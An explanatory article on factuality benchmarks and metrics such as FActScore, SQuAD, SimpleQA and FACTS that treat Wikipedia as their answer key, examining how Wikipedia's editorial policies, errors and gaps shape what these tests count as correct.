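# Factuality benchmarks and metrics that treat Wikipedia as ground truth

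## What does it mean to grade a language model against Wikipedia?

A factuality benchmark tests how often a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gets its facts right. Every such test needs an answer key, which is a text or list of answers that a person or program compares with the model's output. Researchers have very often used Wikipedia as the answer key. Some check a model's sentences directly against the articles, while others write questions whose answers come from the articles. In both cases, the score depends on what Wikipedia's editors wrote as well as on the model.

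*FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) asked PerplexityAI, a search engine built around a language model, for a short biography of Glover Teixeira, a mixed martial arts fighter. The biography claimed that he became an American citizen on 25 November 2023. To grade this claim, an annotator checks the English Wikipedia, which dates his citizenship to November 2020. Because the dates conflict, the annotator marks the claim "not supported" without looking up a naturalisation record.

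In this case the mark is correct, and one can tell without Wikipedia. The newest models in the same paper date from May 2023, so PerplexityAI almost certainly gave the event a date that had not yet arrived. It is harder to judge PerplexityAI's claim that the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to various charities over the years. Wikipedia's article on Kang does not mention any donations, and the claim received the same mark as Teixeira's date, but Kang may have donated without any editor recording it. Min and colleagues classify the case as a contradiction because they think an article would normally mention such a fact if it were true. That inference is fair for a film actor's major roles but much weaker for an actor's private giving.

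"Supported" and "true" are different properties. A claim is supported when the knowledge source, the text the grader consults, backs it up. Min and colleagues hold that the truthfulness of a statement should depend on a source that its users trust. They therefore ask whether that source supports each atomic fact (a short statement with one piece of information) "instead of whether an atomic fact is globally true or false". Their metric, FActScore, is the share of a text's atomic facts that the source supports.

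A claim can also be false even though Wikipedia supports it. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of François de Bourbon-Montpensier, a French nobleman who received the duchy-peerage of Châtellerault in 1515. A table elsewhere in Wikipedia dated the creation of the title to 1492, the year of his birth. A model that repeats the earlier date is wrong, even though the table supports its answer.

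| | Wikipedia supports the claim | Wikipedia does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | Teixeira became a citizen in November 2020 (assuming that his article is right) | Kang Ji-hwan gave money to charities (if he did) |
| **The claim is false** | The Châtellerault title dates from 1492 | Teixeira became a citizen on 25 November 2023 |

The grader can only sort claims into the table's columns, by whether Wikipedia supports them, but people who read the score usually want to know about the rows, which show whether the claims are true. The top right cell holds what one can call correct divergences, which are true answers that contradict Wikipedia or add something it omits. A grader who follows the instructions perfectly will mark all of them wrong.

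Wikipedia sometimes contradicts itself, so a claim's label can depend on which part an annotator reads. PerplexityAI wrote that the 2014 film *Kick* had brought its director, Sajid Nadiadwala, "various debutant director awards". Wikipedia contained the same words, citing a news article that did not support them, but it also had a table that correctly listed one award. The annotator marked the claim not supported. Another annotator who read the sentence but missed the table could reasonably have marked it supported.

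### Wikipedia's three roles in a test

A test can use Wikipedia as the reference for a metric, the source of gold answers, or the retrieval corpus. The incorrect Châtellerault date distorts the results differently in each case.

When a metric such as FActScore uses Wikipedia as its reference, the model writes freely and the grader then looks up each claim. A biography that dates the title to 1492 gains a point if the grader finds the faulty table and loses one if it finds an article with the correct year. Semnani and colleagues note that fact-checking procedures usually assume a consistent source, so the search may stop at the first supporting evidence.

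A gold answer is the answer a dataset records as correct. Dataset builders read an article, write a question or a claim, and store the answer or label beside it. AmbigQA, a set of questions meant to have unique answers, and FEVEROUS, a set of claims with verdicts based on Wikipedia's text and tables, were both built this way. The grader can then test a model without opening Wikipedia. If a builder copied the wrong date, 1492, from a Wikipedia table, the error would stay in the dataset even after an editor corrected the table to 1515, and every later model that answered 1515 would be marked wrong.

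The retrieval corpus is the fixed collection of passages that a system may search before it answers. When Wikipedia is the corpus, the model reads it during the test. A system that retrieves the faulty table and reports 1492 has reported its source accurately, and whether it loses points depends on where the answer key came from. If the key comes from the same table, the system scores a point for a false answer. Min and colleagues remark that PerplexityAI should have earned a perfect score by copying text from the correct Wikipedia page.

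Developers also train language models on Wikipedia, so most models' training data includes some version of the text used to grade them. A good score may therefore partly reflect memorization of that text.

In all of these roles, researchers need to specify which version of Wikipedia they are using, because editors change the articles all the time. They usually choose a snapshot, also called a dump, which is a copy of the whole encyclopedia from one date. Without one, two teams could run the same model a month apart and get different scores because somebody had edited a page in between. Semnani and colleagues used the snapshot of 1 November 2024 so that others could reproduce their results. But a snapshot goes out of date, so the statement that Teixeira became a citizen in November 2020 would count as unsupported against a copy from that summer.

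A person, a simple rule or another language model can do the grading. A rule is enough for short answers, where a program checks whether the model's output contains the recorded name or date. Long texts need a person or a language model to read them. Min and colleagues hired freelancers to do this, then built an automatic version in which a program retrieves passages from Wikipedia, shows them to a language model with the claim, and prompts it to answer "True" or "False". They also tried leaving out the passages. The language model then relies on its own memory, so the test no longer grades claims against Wikipedia.

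Graders also make mistakes. PerplexityAI wrote that Zamfir Arbore had belonged to the staff of *Românul*, and an annotator marked this not supported because Arbore's article does not mention it, although the article on *Românul* does. Min and colleagues count the mark as an annotation error, which is correct by their definition because the knowledge source is the whole of Wikipedia. But a grader with hundreds of claims to check will often read only the most obvious page.

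### The rules that decide what the key contains

Volunteers wrote Wikipedia's rules to run an encyclopedia, but the rules also affect any test that uses Wikipedia. The three core content policies are verifiability, no original research and neutral point of view. Editors revise these policies from time to time, and the description below is based on their April 2024 wording.

In Wikipedia's policy, verifiability means that readers can check that information comes from a reliable source. Even an editor who is certain that something is true may not add it until a reliable source has published it. The policy once read, "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth". The burden of proof lies with the editor who adds or restores material, who meets it by citing a source that directly supports the statement. Other editors may remove material that lacks a needed citation, and they should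 immediately remove contentious, poorly sourced claims about living people.

"Published" sources include documents in public archives and even inscriptions on tombstones, but the requirement that sources be "reliable" is narrower. Editors should look for independent sources with a reputation for checking facts: peer-reviewed work above all in history, medicine and science, then textbooks, books from respected publishers, mainstream magazines and reputable newspapers. Personal websites, social media posts and press releases count as self-published, and editors may use them only in limited circumstances. For example, a person's own statements can support claims about that person if they are not unduly self-serving. If the only record of Kang Ji-hwan's donations were a press release from his agency, an editor could reasonably leave them out, and a model that mentioned them would lose the point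 regardless of their size.

Editors may also omit a fact that has a published source if they agree that it does not improve the article. The policy requires several high-quality sources for exceptional claims, and one warning sign of such a claim is that it contradicts the prevailing view in its field. *Verifiable but not false*, a Wikipedia advice page, suggests that editors might wait three or four years after a court verdict before they write that someone is guilty. If editors follow that suggestion, a model's correct statement about a recent conviction will have no support in Wikipedia.

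Under Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, when sources disagree, editors should describe the significant views that reliable sources have published, attribute each to the people who hold it, and give each space roughly in proportion to its prominence, which Wikipedians call due weight. Views held by a tiny minority need not appear, except in articles devoted to them. This policy serves readers well, but it makes grading harder when an article reports, for example, that two historians argue for different dates. A grader who must return "supported" or "not supported" then has to decide whether to give credit to a model that states one of the dates as fact.

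Fringe theories receive stricter treatment. Wikipedia's notability guideline uses the term for ideas that depart significantly from the prevailing views in their field. Editors must not make such a theory look more widely accepted than it is, and they must base statements about whether it is true on independent reliable sources. This mostly filters out nonsense, but because the definition depends on what specialists accept, the rule also covers correct ideas that they have not yet accepted. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales accepted that consequence in a remark quoted in the no original research policy, saying that a view held only by an extremely small minority does not belong in the encyclopedia, except perhaps in a side article, "whether it's true or not, whether you can prove it, or not".

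Wikipedia's "no original research" policy bars editors from adding facts or ideas for which no reliable published source exists. The source must exist even if the article does not cite it. "The capital of France is Paris" needs no footnote, because nobody doubts that a source could be found. Editors also may not combine A from one source with B from another to reach a conclusion C that neither source states. The policy gives the example of putting the United Nations' aim of keeping the peace beside a count of 160 wars since its creation to imply that it has failed. Routine calculations, such as working out a person's age, are allowed.

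Language models often combine two facts from an article, A and B, to infer a claim C, and many of these inferences are sound. Wikipedia's rules keep C out of the article until somebody publishes it elsewhere, so the grade depends on whether an annotator is willing to combine A and B or looks for a sentence that states C. FActScore's definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, but annotators may reasonably disagree about claims like C.

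Wikipedia's notability guideline determines which subjects get an article. A topic generally qualifies if independent, reliable sources have covered it in some depth, not just mentioned it in passing. Someone known for a single event who otherwise remains a private figure should usually not have a biography. The guideline calls Wikipedia "a lagging indicator" because the outside world must notice a subject before Wikipedia does. It does not regulate what an article contains. Notability also limits which subjects a benchmark can cover if it draws them from Wikipedia. Min and colleagues drew their 183 people from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, and included only those with a Wikipedia page, so their scores don't measure how models describe the many people without one.

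Most of these rules keep out doubtful material, even if some true material is lost too. Wales titled a 2006 message to editors "Zero information is preferred to misleading or false information". If editors follow that preference, a "supported" label is fairly good evidence that a claim is true, but a "not supported" label is weaker evidence that it is false, especially when the article doesn't address the claim. How closely editors follow it is an empirical question that can't be answered from the policies.

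### Why researchers chose Wikipedia

Benchmarks use Wikipedia as an answer key, but Wikipedia's own editors may not cite one article as a source for another, because anyone can write an article. Under the verifiability policy, they should instead find the sources that the article cites, confirm that those sources support the content, and use them directly. A benchmark builder who did the same would have to read the cited source behind every claim. An average biography contains 26 to 41 atomic facts, which helps explain why few have tried.

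The main reason to use Wikipedia is that it covers so many subjects. Min and colleagues wanted to include people of many nationalities, professions and degrees of fame, and judged that Wikipedia covers them reasonably well. Their method also works with other sources, and they suggest news archives for recent events and the research literature for scientific findings. But Wikipedia is tolerably good for many more kinds of question than either of those.

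Wikipedia's citations are a further advantage, because a sceptic can use them to check the answer key itself. Editors must provide an inline citation for quotations, contentious material about living or recently deceased people, and anything that somebody has challenged or is likely to challenge, but many ordinary sentences have none.

Researchers also need a source that does not contradict itself, or the verdict will depend on which page the grader opens. Min and colleagues explicitly assume this for their metric and call Wikipedia "reasonably self-consistent". The qualifier seems right, since Semnani and colleagues estimate that at least 3.3% of the facts in the English Wikipedia contradict another fact in it.

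The remaining reasons are practical. Wikipedia's text carries a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and republish it with attribution, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts the site, offers complete snapshots for download. A research group can therefore download everything, split it into passages, write questions about them, and release the passages and questions together. Using a newspaper archive or a commercial encyclopedia would usually require negotiating with the owner, who might well refuse to let the text circulate.

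## How are Wikipedia articles turned into questions and claims with fixed answers?

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, paid people to write questions about Wikipedia articles and collected enough of them to train neural networks.

### Questions written from a paragraph

Rajpurkar and colleagues ranked English Wikipedia articles by how heavily other articles link to them and drew 536 at random from the top 10,000. They removed tables, pictures and paragraphs under 500 characters, which left 23,215 paragraphs. Crowdworkers earning $9 an hour spent about four minutes on each paragraph, writing up to five questions and highlighting the shortest stretch of text that answered each one. The software disabled copying and pasting so that workers would use their own words. In one paragraph, precipitation "falls under gravity". A worker asked "What causes precipitation to fall?" and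 highlighted "gravity", which became the gold answer. The dataset has 107,785 question-answer pairs.

For each question reserved for testing, at least two more workers chose their own answer. They worked from the same paragraph, so their agreement shows only that the paragraph contains the answer. Nobody had to check whether the paragraph was right. This is harmless in a reading test, where the system receives the paragraph with the question and has to find the answer in it. *Question Answering Survey* (2021) reports that SQuAD 2.0, a later version, added 53,775 questions that cannot be answered from the paragraphs.

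The origin of the answers matters more when the system isn't given the paragraph. In *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017) gave their program, DrQA, a snapshot of the whole English Wikipedia from 21 December 2016. They removed lists, figures and index pages, which left 5,075,182 articles. DrQA first compares the words and word pairs in a question with those in every article, giving rare ones more weight, and retrieves the five closest articles. A neural network then scores the possible answers in each paragraph and picks the best.

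Given the right paragraph, DrQA's neural network matched a gold answer exactly on 69.5% of SQuAD's development questions. When DrQA had to search all of Wikipedia, the figure fell to 27.1%. The search step was not the main cause, since the five articles it retrieved contained the text of the answer for 77.8% of the questions. Chen and colleagues attribute a large part of the drop to the questions, which workers had written while looking at a single paragraph. One worker, reading a passage about a particular university, wrote "What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty?", for which the gold answer is David Bevington. Without the passage, the question has many true answers, but exact-match scoring accepts only that one.

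### Questions that existed before anyone opened the article

*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) starts from anonymised queries that people had typed into Google. An annotator received each query along with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results. The annotator marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and a short answer such as a name, or recorded that the page had neither. The public release includes 307,373 training examples.

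These questions make sense without an accompanying paragraph because people wrote them without one in front of them. Each gold answer still comes from a single Wikipedia page, and the procedure does not require annotators to compare it with other sources. The dataset excludes queries for which Google ranked no Wikipedia page in the top five results, so it leaves out some of what people want to know.

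Search queries are also short and often vague. "Who directed Kick", for instance, could refer to the 2014 Hindi film or the 2009 Telugu film that it remade. AmbigQA splits ambiguous questions into precise ones, each with its own answer. This example would become one question about the 2014 film, with the answer Sajid Nadiadwala, and another about the 2009 film, with the answer Surender Reddy. More precise wording cannot help where Wikipedia contains contradictions, which Semnani and colleagues found behind some of AmbigQA's answers.

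TriviaQA's builders started with trivia questions that already had answers, then matched them to evidence. Chen and colleagues used a similar procedure to create more training material for DrQA. For each question with a known answer, their program retrieved five Wikipedia articles and discarded every paragraph that lacked the answer or the people or places named in the question. From the remaining paragraphs, it kept up to five that shared the most words with the question. For "What part of the atom did Chadwick discover?", whose answer is "neutron", the program found a paragraph about isotopes that credits James Chadwick with the discovery.

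When the answer is chosen before the article, a mistake in Wikipedia cannot affect it, because the article serves only as evidence. But the evidence is weaker, because a program that matches words will keep a paragraph that contains "neutron" and "Chadwick" even if the paragraph doesn't connect the two.

HotpotQA's questions combine facts from two Wikipedia articles. For example, a question might ask where the director of the film *Gigli* was born. The film's article names Martin Brest as the director, and the system then needs the article on Brest to find his birthplace. An error in either article would make the gold answer wrong.

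PopQA draws its questions from Wikidata, where each record links a subject to a value. For example, one record links *Gigli* to Martin Brest under "director", and a program can turn it into "Who was the director of *Gigli*?" This makes it easy to cover obscure subjects, which crowdworkers starting from popular articles would miss. It also means that a gold answer can enter the test without anyone reading a sentence about it.

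### Claims with verdicts

FEVER and its successor FEVEROUS use claims instead of questions. An annotator compares each claim with Wikipedia and assigns one of three labels: Supports, Refutes or Not Enough Information.

Suppose an annotator starts from Wikipedia's statement that New Hampshire adopted the motto "Live Free or Die" in 1945. A claim that repeats this in other words gets the label Supports. If the annotator changes the year to 1954, the claim gets Refutes. A claim that the state's governor disliked the motto would get Not Enough Information, provided that no article covers his opinion. The third label separates claims that Wikipedia doesn't address from claims it contradicts, whereas FActScore labels both "not supported". With three labels, the claim about Kang Ji-hwan's donations would get Not Enough Information, and the false date of Teixeira's citizenship would get Refutes.

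Altering true claims is an efficient way to make false ones because the annotator knows exactly what is wrong, but it works only if the original was true. An annotator who copied the false date of 1492 for the Châtellerault title and then changed it to 1515 would have produced a true claim labeled Refutes. Semnani and colleagues found contradictions of this sort in the source material for FEVEROUS, although they do not describe this particular error.

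*A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) reports that most systems built for FEVER, a dataset of claims, collect articles with the search step from DrQA, a question-answering system. KILT later tied several of these claim and question datasets to one Wikipedia snapshot.

### Three ways to mark an answer

Grading is trivial for claims, which need only a label, but harder for questions, because people and models can phrase the same answer in many ways.

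Rajpurkar and colleagues scored answers to SQuAD questions with two metrics, both of which ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match gives a point if the answer is identical to one of the gold answers. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that appear in the gold answer) and recall (the share of the gold answer's words that appear in the model's answer). If the model's answer has *m* words, the gold answer has *g*, and they share *s*, then F1 = 2*s* / (*m* + *g*). If there are several gold answers, the best match counts.

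The third method uses a language model to mark answers. The model is given the question, the gold answer and the answer to be marked, along with instructions and examples. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses such a grader for SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions. The grader marks each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". The paper illustrates these grades with a question that asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina in the 2022 men's football World Cup. The gold answer is Wout Weghorst. The table below shows the paper's grades alongside the results of SQuAD's two rules, with "90+11" counted as one word.

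| Answer | Exact match | Word overlap (F1) | Grade in SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wout Weghorst | 1 | 1.00 | Correct |
| Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game | 0 | 0.33 | Correct |
| Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst | 0 | 0.50 | Incorrect |
| Virgil van Dijk | 0 | 0.00 | Incorrect |
| I don't know the answer to that question | 0 | 0.00 | Not attempted |

Exact match rejects the second answer, which is correct, because it has extra words. Word overlap does worse here because it rates the answer that wrongly adds a second scorer above the full, correct sentence. Neither rule distinguishes a wrong answer from "I don't know". Both rules suited systems like DrQA, which copy a few words out of an article, but even people lost points under them. When Rajpurkar and colleagues marked one worker's answers against the others', the workers reached only 77.0% by exact match and 86.8%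 by word overlap, mostly because one included a word or two that another left out.

A benchmark whose grader recognises abstentions also needs a rule for scoring them. Wei and colleagues report the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and the share it answers correctly among those it attempts, and combine the two in a harmonic mean called the F-score. If a model answers a share *c* of all questions correctly and attempts a share *a*, its F-score is 2*c* / (1 + *a*). Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and attempted 65%, for an F-score of 35.0. GPT-4o answered 38.2% correctly and attempted nearly all questions, for an F-score of 38.4.

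This score rewards guessing, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. Under the formula, one more attempt raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current score, so GPT-4o would gain from any guess with better than about a 19% chance. They describe an alternative that gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention and a fixed penalty for an error. With a penalty of nine points, a model must be right on more than 90% of its attempts to score above zero, and none of the models they tested came close.

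### How reliable are model graders?

Automated graders seem to do well on short answers. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with the grader on two. The grader did slightly worse in their second check, in which a third annotator answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions. It marked 56 of those answers wrong, but 15 of the 56 were right. Those 15 are a small share of the roughly 960 right answers, but more than a quarter of the answers the grader rejected.

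In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had a grader mark the same answers ten times, then read the ones it marked inconsistently. Some of these were numerical answers. When asked how many UN Volunteers had served in 2019, one model answered 8,333. The gold answer is 8,282, and the original grader marked the reply wrong. Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to each numerical gold answer, in this case 8,199 to 8,365, which made the reply correct. Across 1,073 questions, adding ranges raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 without any change to the model.

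*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) tests graders on longer answers by adding errors to correct ones. The experiments first appeared in a 2025 workshop paper. They use 100 questions from Natural Questions whose long answers run from 250 to 700 characters. A language model paraphrased each gold answer and then altered more and more of its facts in four steps, by changing dates or swapping names. This produced five versions of each answer, and a good grader should score each version lower than the one before.

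Gharsallah and colleagues compared two kinds of grader. One is a language model judge that scores the whole answer against the gold answer. The other, RAGAS, splits both texts into short claims and counts how many agree. They measured how closely the scores fell as the damage increased, with −1 being a perfect correlation. The correlations were between −0.62 and −0.74 for the six judges and −0.87 for RAGAS. On a measure that considers only the order of the versions, the judges ranged from −0.70 to −0.86 and RAGAS reached −0.95.

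RAGAS ran on GPT-4o-mini, while the judges were all open-weight models, so part of the gap might come from the models. Gharsallah and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B in both ways, which allows a fairer comparison. It scored −0.74 as a judge. The result improved to −0.83 when Llama only split the texts into claims and a small specialised model compared them, so splitting the text apparently helps.

One of the study's questions was "Who did the United States win its independence from?", and the gold answer is a paragraph about the Fourth of July. The first three damaged versions move the Declaration of Independence to August, then to 1781, and turn the holiday into "an unofficial event", but in all three the colonies still leave British rule. Only the last version replaces Britain with Spain. A judge that gave the first three high scores would have been right about the question but done badly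 in the study. The levels of damage also reflect how many facts the program changed, which favours a metric that counts facts. The study is therefore good evidence for splitting long answers into claims, but it has little bearing on whether a grader can recognise a name or a date. It also did not test judges as capable as the proprietary models that grade answers in several current benchmarks.

### How far current tests still depend on Wikipedia

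By 2024 TriviaQA and Natural Questions had become too easy for the best models, so Wei and colleagues at OpenAI built SimpleQA to be hard. Annotators wrote its 4,326 questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time, and linked each answer to a web page that supported it. They could keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. A second annotator then answered it without seeing the first answer. The researchers kept the question if the two answers agreed and their sources came from at least two different websites.

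None of these rules mentions Wikipedia, but the annotators used it as a source for about 3,500 of the questions, or four in five. The next most common site, the fan encyclopedia host Fandom, is a source for 410. The two-website rule nominally prevents an answer from relying on Wikipedia alone, but it counts domain names, so a second site that had copied its date from Wikipedia would satisfy it.

Wei and colleagues estimate from the third annotator's answers that about 3% of the questions are faulty. For some, reputable sources disagree. Wikipedia and History.com, for example, give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Others have two right answers, as with the question about the year the Pacific National Exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, since the car was shown there in both 2014 and 2015.

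Haas and colleagues at Google thought SimpleQA needed more thorough cleaning. They allowed each source page to support only one question and removed near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. That left 2,664 questions. They dropped another 809 because the publishers of the source pages restrict how AI companies may use their sites. Balancing the topics and answer types reduced the total to 1,218. They then removed 145 of these, or about 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. Finally, they discarded the easiest questions and kept 1,000.

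Twelve per cent is four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues estimated. Part of the difference probably arose because Haas and colleagues, at several selection steps, preferred questions that leading models had answered wrongly. If a gold answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question looks difficult and is kept. Any benchmark that selects for difficulty will collect bad gold answers in this way unless somebody checks them afterwards. Haas and colleagues did check, and they corrected some answers instead of removing the question. They do not give Wikipedia's share of the remaining sources, but they report a "strong prevalence of established encyclopedias".

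*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's suite of four factuality tests. One of them, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 questions for models to answer from memory, and every answer must have explicit support in Wikipedia. The test requires this because models have probably seen Wikipedia's text in training, not because Wikipedia is always right. A wrong answer therefore suggests that the model failed to retain the text.

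The questions reflect what many users want to know, with a preference for less common topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted an answer to each using a search tool, and Cheng and colleagues kept a question only if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported the draft. They then tested five open-weight models without search and kept only the questions that none answered correctly. Three people checked each remaining question-answer pair against the whole web. They had to reject a pair if reliable sources contradicted the answer or the topic was in dispute, and they had to find a Wikipedia page that confirmed the answer. If a simple correction would fix a pair, they could supply one, which another person reviewed.

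This procedure guards against Wikipedia's errors better than SQuAD or Natural Questions did, because an answer has to agree with Wikipedia and hold up when checked against other sources. It also means that the test excludes facts missing from Wikipedia and includes few disputed ones. Some weak items still got through. One published example gives the record of the boxer Cristian Mijares as 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws. The rules require facts that are fixed or tied to a date, but an undated record can change until the boxer retires for good.

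FACTS Search, another part of the suite, lets models search the web, but programs generated 1,200 of its 1,884 questions from Wikipedia articles. For 932 of those, a program took a simple question and replaced its subject with a description, so that "What is the birthplace of John Lennon" might become a question about the birthplace of "Yoko Ono's spouse". This can easily make a clear question ambiguous, as it does here, because Ono has married three times. Cheng and colleagues had three people check whether each question had a unique answer, and kept only the questions that all three approved.

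PreciseWikiQA, a test in *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), generates 5,000 new questions for each evaluation so that developers cannot train on them in advance. A program sorts 44,754 Wikipedia pages into ten groups by how central they are in the network of links, picks 500 from each group, and chooses a random section of each page. A language model writes a question about the section and, in a separate step, answers it from the same text. Bang and colleagues checked a sample of the gold answers and found 2.8% wrong. A companion test, LongWiki, asks for paragraph-length answers to 250 prompts and checks their claims against Wikipedia.

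Bang and colleagues define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, and they use Wikipedia to stand in for the training data. They do not present any of this as a test of truth, and by their definition a model that repeats an error from its training data is not hallucinating. The definition is coherent, but the scoring does not fully match it. If Wikipedia has a date wrong and a model gives the correct date from another website in its training data, PreciseWikiQA will count the answer as a hallucination.

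The table shows the highest share of questions that any model answered correctly without search in each study. All of these models now have successors.

| Test | Questions | Best model | Correct | Runner-up | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7% | GPT-4o, 38.2% | November 2024 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | OpenAI o3, 51.6% | September 2025 |
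| PreciseWikiQA | 5,000 per run | GPT-4o | 52.6% | Llama 3.3 70B, 39.8% | July 2025 |
| FACTS Parametric | 2,104 | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 63.2% | December 2025 |

A model's ranking can depend on how a test treats questions the model declines to answer. On FACTS Parametric, o3 answered 57.0% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions and o3 only 1.9%, so GPT-5 had the higher accuracy on the questions it attempted, 64.3% compared with 58.2%. On PreciseWikiQA, Llama 3.1 405B gave a wrong or unverifiable answer in 26.8% of its attempts, the lowest rate of the 13 models, but it refused more than half of the questions.

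Google's models rank first and second on FACTS Parametric, a Google benchmark for which Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers and grades the responses. Cheng and colleagues tested the grading by adding o3 and Grok 4 as graders, and the ranking stayed the same. This test cannot reveal any advantage from the earlier use of Gemini's drafts to help select the questions, because all the graders use the same gold answers.

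## How does FActScore measure precision against Wikipedia?

A gold answer works when a question has one short answer. It does not work for a biography, because the same person can have many accurate biographies, and those that language models write are often partly right. Min and colleagues found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported with unsupported information. FActScore gives partial credit for such texts by scoring their factual precision. For a text *y*, this is

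*f*(*y*) = (supported atomic facts in *y*) / (all atomic facts in *y*)

A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts that it answers. Prompts that it declines drop out of the average.

The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact has the same weight, and that the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they thought this pairing met the assumptions reasonably well. Biographies mostly contain specific, checkable statements, whereas an essay on a political dispute would fail the first assumption.

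### Scoring a short biography

One system in the study wrote that the entertainer Ylona Garcia had appeared in several television shows, and named three. We can treat that sentence as a complete biography with eight atomic facts, which annotators labeled as follows.

| Atomic fact | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been on several television shows | Supported |
| She was on *ASAP* | Supported |
| *ASAP* is short for *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party* | Supported |
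| *ASAP* is a television show | Supported |
| She was on *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | Not supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* is a television show | Irrelevant |
| She was on *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television show | Irrelevant |

Wikipedia supports four of the eight facts, so the score is 50%. Annotators label a fact irrelevant when it only elaborates on an earlier one that Wikipedia does not support, or when it has nothing to do with the person in the prompt. They do not check such facts, so the two labeled irrelevant here may well be true, but both still count in the total. Without them, the score would be four out of six, or 67%.

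Suppose the same model writes a second biography with 20 facts, of which Wikipedia supports 18. That biography scores 90%, so the model's FActScore is 70%, the average of 50% and 90%. Pooling all 28 facts would have given 79%, but FActScore weights each biography equally, regardless of length. If the model responds to a third prompt by saying it does not know the person, its score stays at 70%.

Equal weights also mean that "*ASAP* is a television show" counts as much as any fact about Garcia's life, so a model could raise its score with trivial statements. The splitting step makes this worse by producing overlapping facts. One example in Min and colleagues' splitting prompt is a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins, whom NASA selected in 1963 as part of its third group. The example splits this into five facts: Collins became an astronaut, he was one of the third group, he was one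 of the third group selected, NASA did the selecting, and it did so in 1963. If the year were wrong, four of the five facts would still count as correct. *TriQua* (2026) separates a basic statement from its details and counts repeated information once. On the 157 ChatGPT biographies from the original study, this brought the number of facts closer to the human annotators' count.

### What the human study found

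The 2023 human study tested versions of InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI that newer ones have since replaced. Min and colleagues chose the 183 people by sorting candidates into 20 groups, one for each combination of four world regions and five levels of prominence, and sampling evenly across the groups. They measured prominence by mentions in Wikipedia or page views, whichever was higher. They prompted each system with "Tell me a bio of" followed by the person's name.

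InstructGPT first split each biography into facts, and annotators revised the results, splitting facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Freelancers with fact-checking experience then labeled the facts for about $4 per biography. In the table below, the four rows of labels and refusals add up to 100% of the prompts. The last row is a rough recalculation that excludes the irrelevant facts.

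| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Supported | 42.3% | 50.0% | 64.9% |
| Irrelevant | 14.0% | 8.3% | 14.8% |
| Not supported | 43.2% | 27.5% | 11.1% |
| Declined to answer | 0.5% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| **FActScore** | **42.5%** | **58.3%** | **71.5%** |
| Score without irrelevant facts | 49% | 65% | 85% |

ChatGPT answered 85.8% of the prompts. Its FActScore is 58.3%, which is the share of supported facts (50.0%) divided by that response rate. The divisor includes irrelevant facts, which account for 8.3%.

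This matters most for PerplexityAI. Min and colleagues were surprised that it scored only 71.5% despite using a search engine, but irrelevant facts account for more than half of the shortfall. When asked about John Estes, for example, PerplexityAI described William Estes, an actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*. About a quarter of its biographies contained such off-topic sentences, compared with about 1% for the other two systems. These sentences are a real fault in a biography, but they reflect a search error and give little evidence about whether the statements were true.

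Scores were much lower for less prominent people. ChatGPT's dropped from 80% for the best known to 16% for the most obscure, and PerplexityAI's roughly halved despite its access to search. Part of this drop may be because Wikipedia tends to have shorter articles on obscure people, which support fewer true statements about them. All three systems also did worse towards the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest that models put common facts such as nationality and profession first, and that early mistakes lead to later ones. PerplexityAI gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so a citation did not indicate that a sentence was accurate.

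### Where annotators disagreed

Two people independently labeled a tenth of the biographies. They agreed on 96% of the facts from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from PerplexityAI. In a typical PerplexityAI biography of 41 facts, they would disagree on about five, which is about as many as the annotators labeled not supported. However, disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel in the average.

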